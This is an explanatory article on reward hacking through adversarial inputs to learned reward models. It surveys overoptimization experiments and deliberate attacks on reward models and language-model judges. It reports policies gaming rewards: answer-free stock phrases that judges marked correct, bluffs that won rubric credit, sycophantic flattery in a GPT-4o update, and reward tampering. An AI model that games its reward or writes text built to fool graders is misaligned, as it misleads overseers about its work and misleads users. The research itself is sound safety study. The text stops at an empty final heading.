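# Reward hacking through adversarial inputs to learned reward functions

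## The 2016 claim about learned rewards

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that does not serve the designer's intent. It occurs mostly in reinforcement learning, where a system acts, receives a number (the reward) for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring larger numbers. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Most things people want from a machine have no score, so someone must either write a formula for the reward or train a second model to supply it.

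*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists six ways in which reward hacking can occur. One of them, "Abstract Rewards", starts from the claim that sophisticated reward functions will need to refer to abstract concepts, which neural networks may have to learn. These networks can be vulnerable to "adversarial counterexamples", inputs found by searching for the network's mistakes. More broadly, the paper argues, a learned reward over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking "if it has pathologically high values along at least one dimension".

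These are two separate claims. The paper's recurring example is a fictional robot that cleans an office. Nobody can write a formula for "clean", so suppose the designer trains a network on photographs of offices and uses its scores as the robot's reward. The claim about counterexamples is that very close to a photograph of a dirty office there is an almost identical image that the network scores as spotless. The claim about dimensions also allows for images that look unlike anything familiar. Perhaps the cleaner offices in the photographs had shinier floors because they were freshly mopped. The network may then give higher scores the shinier the floor gets, without limit, and a robot that floods the office will outscore one that cleans it, even if the network is sound in every other dimension.

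The passage is heavily hedged and reports no experiment. In 2016, research on image classifiers already strongly supported the half of the claim about adversarial counterexamples. The other half is conditional, and the passage gives no evidence of how often trained reward functions meet the condition.

### Adversarial inputs

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made barely perceptible changes to pictures that caused image classifiers to mislabel them. They found these changes by maximizing the network's error. The same change could also cause errors in a different network trained on different data.

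Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation for why such examples exist. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε in the direction its weight favors, the total changes by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With thousands of inputs, the total can change a lot even when each shift is too small to see. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. In one test, a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error on altered digits that people could still read. Goodfellow and his colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, because they work well on naturally occurring data but fail at points that such data almost never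 reach.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that in convolutional networks (the usual type for images) with random weights, a single step along the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, typically flips the output. For an input x made of d numbers, the step's length is of order ‖x‖/√d, which is on the order of one percent of the input's length when d is 10,000. The proof covers untrained networks of fixed depth, not reward models, but it suggests that the weakness does not depend on bad training data.

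Any poor response that a reward model scores highly is an adversarial input, even if the change that raised its score is perceptible.

### Training on pairs

People find it hard to give consistent scores and much easier to say which of two things is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built on this: contractors compared video clips of one to two seconds, a network learned a reward from their choices, and a policy (the model in training) learned to maximize that reward. For text, a labeler sees two responses, A and B, to the same prompt and picks one. The reward model gives each response a number r, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between the numbers into a probability:

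P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here σ is the logistic function, so equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues noted that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference in points giving the chance of winning. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)) over the labelers' choices. This is logistic regression on score differences, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, still presents it that way.

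Because the formula contains only the gap between two scores, adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 8 has no meaning by itself. Pairs can therefore identify only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains in its statistical account of the method. The formula also has no term for kinds of response that no labeler saw. The network still scores them, but only by extrapolation.

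### How optimization finds the errors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model in this way to summarize Reddit posts. The quantity they maximized was

R = r − β log(π(response) / π₀(response))

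where π is the probability that the current policy gives to the response, π₀ is the probability under the policy at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the current policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy favors responses that it used to write rarely. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer. It also keeps the outputs near the kind of text on which the reward model trained, which is the more important purpose here. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out the same penalized objective, so the recipe has lasted.

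Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, so the policy needs no further training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) computed its KL divergence from the starting policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. They also warned against using KL to compare best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same gain.

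Both methods turn rare errors into common ones, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose a reward model judges 999 in every 1,000 ordinary responses sensibly, and the remaining one is a poor response with a score above all the rest. A test on random responses would make the model look excellent. Best-of-n, however, keeps the bad response whenever it turns up among the n, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

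- about 10% for n = 100
- about 63% for n = 1,000
- over 99% for n = 5,000

Reinforcement learning produces the same result by reweighting responses. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. If a bad response scores 10β above the others, which all score the same, its odds rise about 22,000-fold. A starting probability of 0.1% would become 96%. With no penalty, the best policy writes only the top-scoring response, so the quality of its output depends on whether the reward model is accurate at its maximum, where labelers have probably supplied no data.

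Real reward models can also be accurate on average but unreliable under optimization. On summaries of news articles, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). Yet it favored longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the better version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Under heavy optimization, an earlier version's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar failure in the video game Pong. When the reward predictor learned only from early play, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys.

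### Neighboring causes

Amodei and colleagues list Goodhart's law separately from abstract rewards. The law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In their example, a designer notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain. The measurement is accurate, but the designer has chosen the wrong thing to measure. With an abstract reward, the designer has chosen the right thing, cleanliness, but the network measures it incorrectly for some inputs. Better data could in principle fix the network's errors, but measuring bleach use more precisely would not fix the robot's reward.

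The line is not a firm one, and later writers mostly treat a faulty reward model as a case of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four kinds:

- Regressional: picking whatever has the highest proxy also picks for the noise in the proxy.
- Extremal: optimization moves into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The flooded office belongs here.
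- Causal: acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. If good answers tend to be long because they are informative, padding adds length and no quality.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, describes the extremal kind in a way that fits reward models well. Typical outputs avoid the problem, but optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. Gao and colleagues quantified the contrast with the regressional kind. If true quality and independent noise are both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward adds, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of true quality, or half a point if the variances are equal. This gain is less than a full point but never negative. So when true quality falls as the proxy rises, either the noise has a different distribution or another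 mechanism is at work. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the extremal kind.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. They called Goodhart's law weak where further optimization is useless and strong where it does harm, and long tails make the strong form more likely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this line of work to errors that are not independent of the goal. The phrase "pathologically high values" in the 2016 passage is close to an informal description of a long tail.

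Despite the name, an adversarial input is usually a case of extremal Goodhart, because the policy can find it just by optimizing its score, without planning to fool anyone. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, but those were GPT-3 models, and the judgment does not apply to current systems.

Environmental embedding, another of the six causes, is easier to tell apart. A physical system has to compute the reward, and an agent that can reach that system may change it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) called this reward tampering and contrasted it with reward gaming. A robot that floods the floor is gaming, because the network runs as designed but returns a bad answer. A robot that overwrites the stored score or the network's code is tampering. A more accurate reward model helps only against gaming,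 while preventing tampering requires secure software and hardware.

The remaining three causes are easier to distinguish. An agent may see only part of the world, so a robot rewarded for finding no mess could close its eyes. A complicated system may contain an ordinary software bug. A reward may also reinforce itself, as when an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular.

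Sometimes the labelers are wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The reward model correctly predicted what people would approve, so it had no error to exploit. A more accurate reward model would not have helped, because the labelers needed a better view.

### What an agent can present

Leike and colleagues pointed out that an agent in training, unlike an attacker on an image classifier, generally cannot set every pixel of its input. It has to produce the adversarial input through its actions in the environment. For example, the cleaning robot can flood a floor but cannot add a faint pattern of numbers to its camera feed. This limit weakens the counterexample claim much more than the claim about dimensions. Leike and colleagues still considered reward gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of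 reward modeling". They thought improving the reward model could solve it in principle, but were uncertain whether this would work in practice.

The limit is much looser for a language model, because the policy writes the text that the reward model reads and so can in principle present any string. The remaining difficulty is finding a string that scores highly. An attacker with the reward model's weights can search for one by following the gradient. A policy in ordinary RLHF gets only a score for each response it samples, and because it starts out writing fluent prose, it very rarely samples strange strings. Later attacks did find gibberish that scores highly, but that does not mean training will find it.

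Amodei and colleagues proposed three remedies that bear on this cause. The first is counterexample resistance, for instance through training the network on adversarial inputs. They expected counterexample resistance to address only a subset of reward hacking. The second is to combine multiple rewards by taking their average, minimum or a quantile, though they warned that some bad behaviors might raise all the rewards at once. The third is to make the reward function an agent that looks for cases the system rates highly and a human rates low, which they called an adversarial reward function.

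## Experiments and theory where the true reward is known

A reward model's score can rise because the responses are improving or because the policy is exploiting an error in the reward model. To tell which, an experimenter needs a second measure of success that isn't used in training. Researchers have used video game scores, the output of a larger reward model, and the results of running programs.

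### Frozen reward models in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. In most runs, a program compared pairs of clips lasting under two seconds and picked the clip that had earned more points. A reward model learned from up to 6,800 of these comparisons, and the agent maximized the model's output. The two trained together, so new comparisons came from the agent's current behavior.

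Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. This did not help significantly in any game, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. Mistimed rewards were part of the cause. The reward models generally tracked the score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and in some games an agent could exploit rewards that arrived slightly early or late.

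An annotator who kept providing labels could mark an exploit down as soon as the agent used it often. The score still dropped temporarily in some of these runs, especially with noisy labels, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent hacking only with frozen reward models. Each of these had already guided one agent to a good result while the model was still being updated.

### Measuring overoptimization with a gold model

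Gao and colleagues wanted a curve rather than a few cases, which takes far more labels than people can affordably supply. They therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. Its score, the gold reward, counts as true quality in the experiment. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. Gao and colleagues held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

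The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward R closely followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is zero for the starting policy. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the method. The second formula cannot hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope becomes infinite there.

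With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling would go like this:

| d | KL divergence | n | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

In this example, 22,000 samples give no better a result than 6. The peak is always at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), so halving β would double the peak's height and move it to a KL divergence of 16.

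A formula with two free coefficients can fit many curves after the fact, so Gao and colleagues also tested whether theirs could predict new data. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), before sampling up to n = 60,000 (about 10). The formula predicted the new results accurately.

Larger proxies overoptimized less, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with proxy size to predict the height of the peak. For reinforcement learning, α barely changed, so nearly all the improvement came from a smaller β. More data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. One pass over four times as much data gave a substantial gain, but four passes over the same data gave none. Some later papers cite these findings backwards, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*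 (2023), which tests ensembles in the same setup, describes them correctly.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the smaller one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, both small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about whether a far more capable policy would find more errors in the proxy reward.

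Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they added it, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at any given KL divergence, but not a higher gold reward. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, as stopping training early would. They cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

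The same rise and fall occurs in direct preference optimization and related methods, which have no separate reward model. They train the policy directly on the labeled pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on policies with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold measure. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, though a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. Policies with a loose limit on KL divergence did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

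Rafailov and colleagues suggested that the labeled pairs leave most responses unconstrained. Suppose one labeler prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either with C. A policy that splits its probability equally between A and B minimizes the training loss, but so does a policy that always writes C.

Fresh labels prevented lasting trouble in Atari, and they also help language models. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add across rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds with a gold model. Overoptimization shrank from one round to the next but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Starting each round from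 the original policy was the most robust choice, though it left less room for optimization.

### Why noise alone does not explain the fall

Independent, normally distributed noise slows the growth of gold reward but cannot reverse it. Suppose true quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, and best-of-n sampling keeps the response with the highest sum. On average, the quality of that response is then:

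- 1.8 above the mean for n = 100
- 2.7 above the mean for n = 10,000
- 3.4 above the mean for n = 1,000,000

Each hundredfold increase in sampling improves the true quality of the selected output by less than the one before, but it always improves it, because a high proxy reward is evidence of high quality as well as of luck. The proxy reward still overstates the quality of the selected output.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses that were out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples the proxy was trained on. On this reading, α reflects the loss to noise and β mostly reflects out-of-distribution failures, so larger proxies, which have a smaller β, are more robust. Their experiment did not test this explanation separately, and the proxy's errors could have caused the fall in other ways.

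### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved theorems that formalize the idea of "pathologically high values". They treat the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. When the error is heavy-tailed, for any target proxy reward there is a policy that reaches it on average while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. If true quality is light-tailed, that policy is essentially no better than the starting policy.

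A hypothetical example shows why a KL penalty cannot prevent this. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, so that one response in a trillion has an error above 10,000. A new policy writes such responses one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward rises by more than 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²), or 0.02. If the policy instead writes responses with errors above a million, once in 100,000 responses, the average still rises by more than 10, and the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. If the chance of an error above x were e^(−x), a gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of about 10 in both cases, so the penalty would have some effect.

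Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, then the true quality of the best policy for the penalized proxy reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues then examined the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored random strings with both models and ordinary chat responses with the larger one. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, and so light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings did not change this conclusion. The best string it found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and add less than 0.03 to the average reward. The search covered only a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so heavy tails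 might still exist.

If the errors of reward models are light-tailed and independent of quality, they should not produce the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, large errors occur only on middling responses, so those responses get the highest proxy scores and true quality stalls. If large errors were most common on poor responses, true quality would fall. They also considered whether OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open models did not.

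*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* proves theorems implying that when error and goal are both light-tailed, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect. This seems to conflict with Kwa and colleagues' explanation, and the cause of the curve is much less well established than its shape.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) called a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over all possible policies, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank every policy identically. Practically every learned reward is therefore hackable, but they stressed that this does not mean hacking will occur.

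### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since proposed one. The largest attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest that the policy may move from its start.

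In their theoretical model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels carry no information about any others. Even a perfect learner can therefore do no better than pick the best of 2M draws, and the best of m normal draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. The KL budget imposes a similar ceiling, because a policy with budget K can choose roughly the best of e^K responses. The lower ceiling decides the outcome. A KL budget far above log M therefore buys no further attainable gain and only adds a risk of overoptimization. (The full result also includes a factor for how widely comparisons apply across prompts.)

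Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M in an updated version of the gold-model experiment. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, sampled up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. With noise-free labels, a straight line in √log M fit these maximums with an R² between 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Noise that changed about a third of the labels lowered the R² to around 0.95.

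The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact √log M formula. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, R² was 0.992 for √log M, 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. With noisy labels, log M fitted that proxy slightly better than √log M. For both larger proxies, statistical tests favored √log M over log M when the labels were noise-free.

If the law holds, extra data of the same kind has little effect. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only about 40%. Another 40% would take roughly 60 billion comparisons. But the theorem assumes that the pairs were chosen without any knowledge of their rewards. It does not cover the method Ibarz and colleagues used to limit exploits, which was to collect labels on the policy's new behavior during training.

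The law also describes a ceiling on the gain, so it does not explain why gold reward falls after its peak. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy. They left human preferences to future work.

### When the gold reward is wrong

In most of these language-model experiments, the output of another model stands in for the true reward, and that model also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n sampling chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, it chose "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 30,000, it chose a sentence about potholes, which had a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55, so the gold model as well as the proxy scored the worse answer higher.

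The riddle is only one example, but it shows how a gold model can hide a failure. A proxy trained on the gold model's labels may also learn its mistakes, and those shared mistakes then count as quality in the experiment. Gao and colleagues listed correlation between reward models among the reasons their results might not carry over to human labelers. Where the errors overlap, the measured drop in quality is probably smaller than the real one. The setup also leaves out cases where human labels differ from what people actually want.

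*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) computes the gold reward by executing code, which is a firmer standard than a model's judgment. When a learned verifier, a model that predicts whether an answer is correct, chose the best of N answers, the gold reward peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048. When execution was used to choose instead, the gold reward rose steadily to 0.83. The rise and fall is therefore not just a product of using one model to grade another.

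Gao and colleagues also warned that their scaling laws might not hold for policies strong enough to actively manipulate a proxy, which theirs were not. Their curves show the effect of optimization that runs into a reward model's errors without seeking them. If a policy deliberately looked for those errors, the true reward could peak sooner or fall faster.

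## Deliberate attacks and real training runs

Other researchers have deliberately searched for errors in reward models. Their attacks usually succeed, but that doesn't show whether ordinary training would ever produce the same responses.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Their attacker was a language model that learned by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as its only feedback. Before scoring, a fixed rule swapped each token (a word or part of a word) for another, so fluent text from the attacker reached the reward model as nonsense. After training on 10,000 real user prompts, they tested the attacker on 100 others. The average scores were:

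- GPT-5's answers: +17.48
- random tokens: −3.42
- the attacker's gibberish: +33.64 under one swapping rule and +43.78 under another

Under the second rule, all 800 of the attacker's responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 26 points corresponds to odds of about 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

Being out of distribution is not enough to earn a high score. The random token sequences were also unlike anything in the reward model's training data, yet none of them outscored GPT-5. The swapping rule was not enough either, since the attacker's responses under the second rule averaged −18.15 before it had any training. The attacker found high-scoring text by searching for it. The reward model scores most out-of-distribution text low and a little of it extremely high, which is close to what Amodei and colleagues described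 in 2016.

A second Skywork reward model, built on Qwen, failed in the same way. The gibberish averaged +16.86 and +14.81, against +8.12 for GPT-5's answers.

### Responses that two reward models dispute

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker more guidance by training it to write responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. They treated this disagreement as a sign that the target was wrong, so the attacker needed no human labels.

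In a synthetic test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and the attacker targeted a smaller reward model trained on its labels. Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the target scored a response above average for the prompt while the gold reward was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. With four tries per prompt, the attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues overoptimized an ordinary policy by training it for three times the best number of steps, and it succeeded on 1.34% of prompts.

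So the target had serious errors that ordinary training almost never reached. The overtrained policy often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. But the comparison covers only one policy, which had 8 billion parameters and was trained for 150 steps. A more capable policy or a longer run might reach more of the errors.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models. Here an attack succeeded if the judge preferred the response that the reward model had scored lower:

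| Target | Attack, human judges | Attack, Llama 405B as judge | Overoptimization, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 82% | 18% |

They describe these as success rates of over 80%, which slightly overstates the result for the largest model. The AI judge's 24% is a bigger discrepancy, and they suspect that adversarial responses can fool AI judges too. The test for overoptimization is much looser than the one that gave 1.34%, so its rates look high in comparison. It counts any pair that the reward model and the judge rank differently, and the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues ranked a third of ordinary pairs differently from labelers.

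The 27B model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the 340B model to text without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly to the 27B model and not at all between the two Nemotron models, unlike the image perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues, which often worked on several networks.

### What benchmark accuracy measures

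These reward models all ranked near the top of public benchmarks. RewardBench 2 measures how often a reward model prefers the better response in six areas: factuality, instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and handling ties. Its score is an average over a fixed set of responses, so it gives little information about the highest-scoring response a search could find.

An accurate reward model can still make unstable judgments of ordinary text. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines the Llama-based Skywork model that Zhang and colleagues attacked, which is 87.0% accurate on RewardBench 2. The test began with pairs of responses that the model ranked correctly. A program found the words that most influenced the scores, and GPT-4o reworded them while trying to keep the meaning. These steps were repeated until the ranking flipped, up to a limit of 15 times.

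Rewording flipped 41% of the correct rankings on a set of harmlessness comparisons and 63% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods. The model ranked only 62% of the harmlessness pairs correctly before the attack and about 37% after it. A simpler change, which added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, flipped 36% of the correct rankings on the harmlessness set and 85% on TruthfulQA.

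Some of these flips may be reasonable. In one published example, the rewording made a gentle reply about drinking breezier, which might change a person's preference too. The model also ranked only 28% of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly before any change. An automatic measure of text similarity decided which answers counted as worse, so some of the model's apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

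### Judges, step graders and checklists

A general language model can also supply the reward by comparing a response with a reference answer and returning yes or no. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges with ten responses that contained no answer. Some were just a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one.

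Llama 3 70B accepted the ten responses 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and o1 6%. Some rates for a single response on a single benchmark were much higher than the model's average, such as 58% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Despite its 67% average, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

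One possible reason is that the judge works out the answer itself and then treats the response as if it had given that answer. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out of Qwen2.5-72B's instructions, its acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on grade-school arithmetic, but only from 62% to 50% on a set of general reasoning questions.

Process reward models score each step of a solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a solution or changing its length hardly affected the scores of two such models, Skywork-7B and Qwen-7B, which is the desired behavior. The models responded inconsistently to logical errors. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen's barely changed. When they inserted false assumptions, Qwen penalized some solutions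 heavily but failed to penalize many others. The researchers suggest that these models mainly detect text that reads like reasoning.

They also used the models' gradients to search for 100-token sequences that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The attack raised a smaller Skywork model's score from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same sequence worked on new problems. Skywork-7B's score rose only slightly. The attack failed on Qwen-7B, whose score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. This may be partly due to the scoring rule, which takes the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution.

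A checklist might seem harder to fool than a single overall score. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model to grade answers about images against a list of criteria, then searched it for weaknesses. They found three kinds of bluff that won undeserved credit:

- technical-sounding language in place of the answer
- elaborate algebra with a bare assertion that it simplifies to the right result
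- mostly sound reasoning followed by the wrong final choice

The reward model gave undeserved credit on 18% of the criteria it applied to bluffs, compared with 19% to 22% for three variants of the design. All four were 94.6% to 95.3% accurate on regular responses. The most accurate was a variant that gave undeserved credit on 21% of the criteria for bluffs, so a developer who chose by accuracy on regular responses would have picked a model that bluffs fooled more often than the standard design.

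### Errors that training found by itself

Zhao and colleagues found this failure by accident while training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence rose sharply. It had stopped solving problems and was writing only the stock phrases that introduce a solution, which the judge kept marking correct. This led the researchers to put together their list of empty responses.

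Milder habits can appear even when the policy stays close to its starting point. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 405 billion parameters against learned reward models and held the KL divergence near 0.15. They asked GPT-4o to look for signs of reward hacking. The Llama models had only mild habits, such as opening with "Certainly" or closing with an offer of more information. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began nearly every response with "Unfortunately" and a phrase such as "I must inform you". Many of these responses were truthful, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a style that scored well regardless of content.

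The reward may not be the only cause. The policy first learned to imitate preferred responses, and reinforcement learning then changed it only a little. If 0.15 is the divergence over a whole response, that is enough to raise the share of responses with a particular opening from 75% to 95%, but not to make a rare opening universal.

DeepSeek avoided the problem when training its R1 model to reason by using rules to check answers in mathematics and code. In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek explained that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes extra computing and complicates the process. It still needed learned rewards for general helpfulness, but used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because more steps could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek presumably considered the problem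 serious, but its decision does not show how often reward hacking occurs elsewhere.

### Flattery and the raters' own preferences

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In an account published that May, it blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI noted that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

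The reward model may have made no error, as with the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. If users do give more thumbs-up to flattery, the model predicted their ratings correctly. It would be in error only if it overrated flattery relative to those ratings. OpenAI points mainly to the ratings and the weight they received.

Hollinsworth and colleagues wrote the labeling rule themselves, which makes the difference easier to see in their experiment. About 73% of the time, their simulated cheap labeler preferred a lie that the lie detector had missed over the truth. A reward model that favors such lies has learned its labels correctly. When the detector missed at least a fifth of lies, larger reward models learned this preference better than smaller ones. The stock openings are more likely to involve a reward-model error, since the labeling rule did not depend on style.

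### Whether the attacks matter for training

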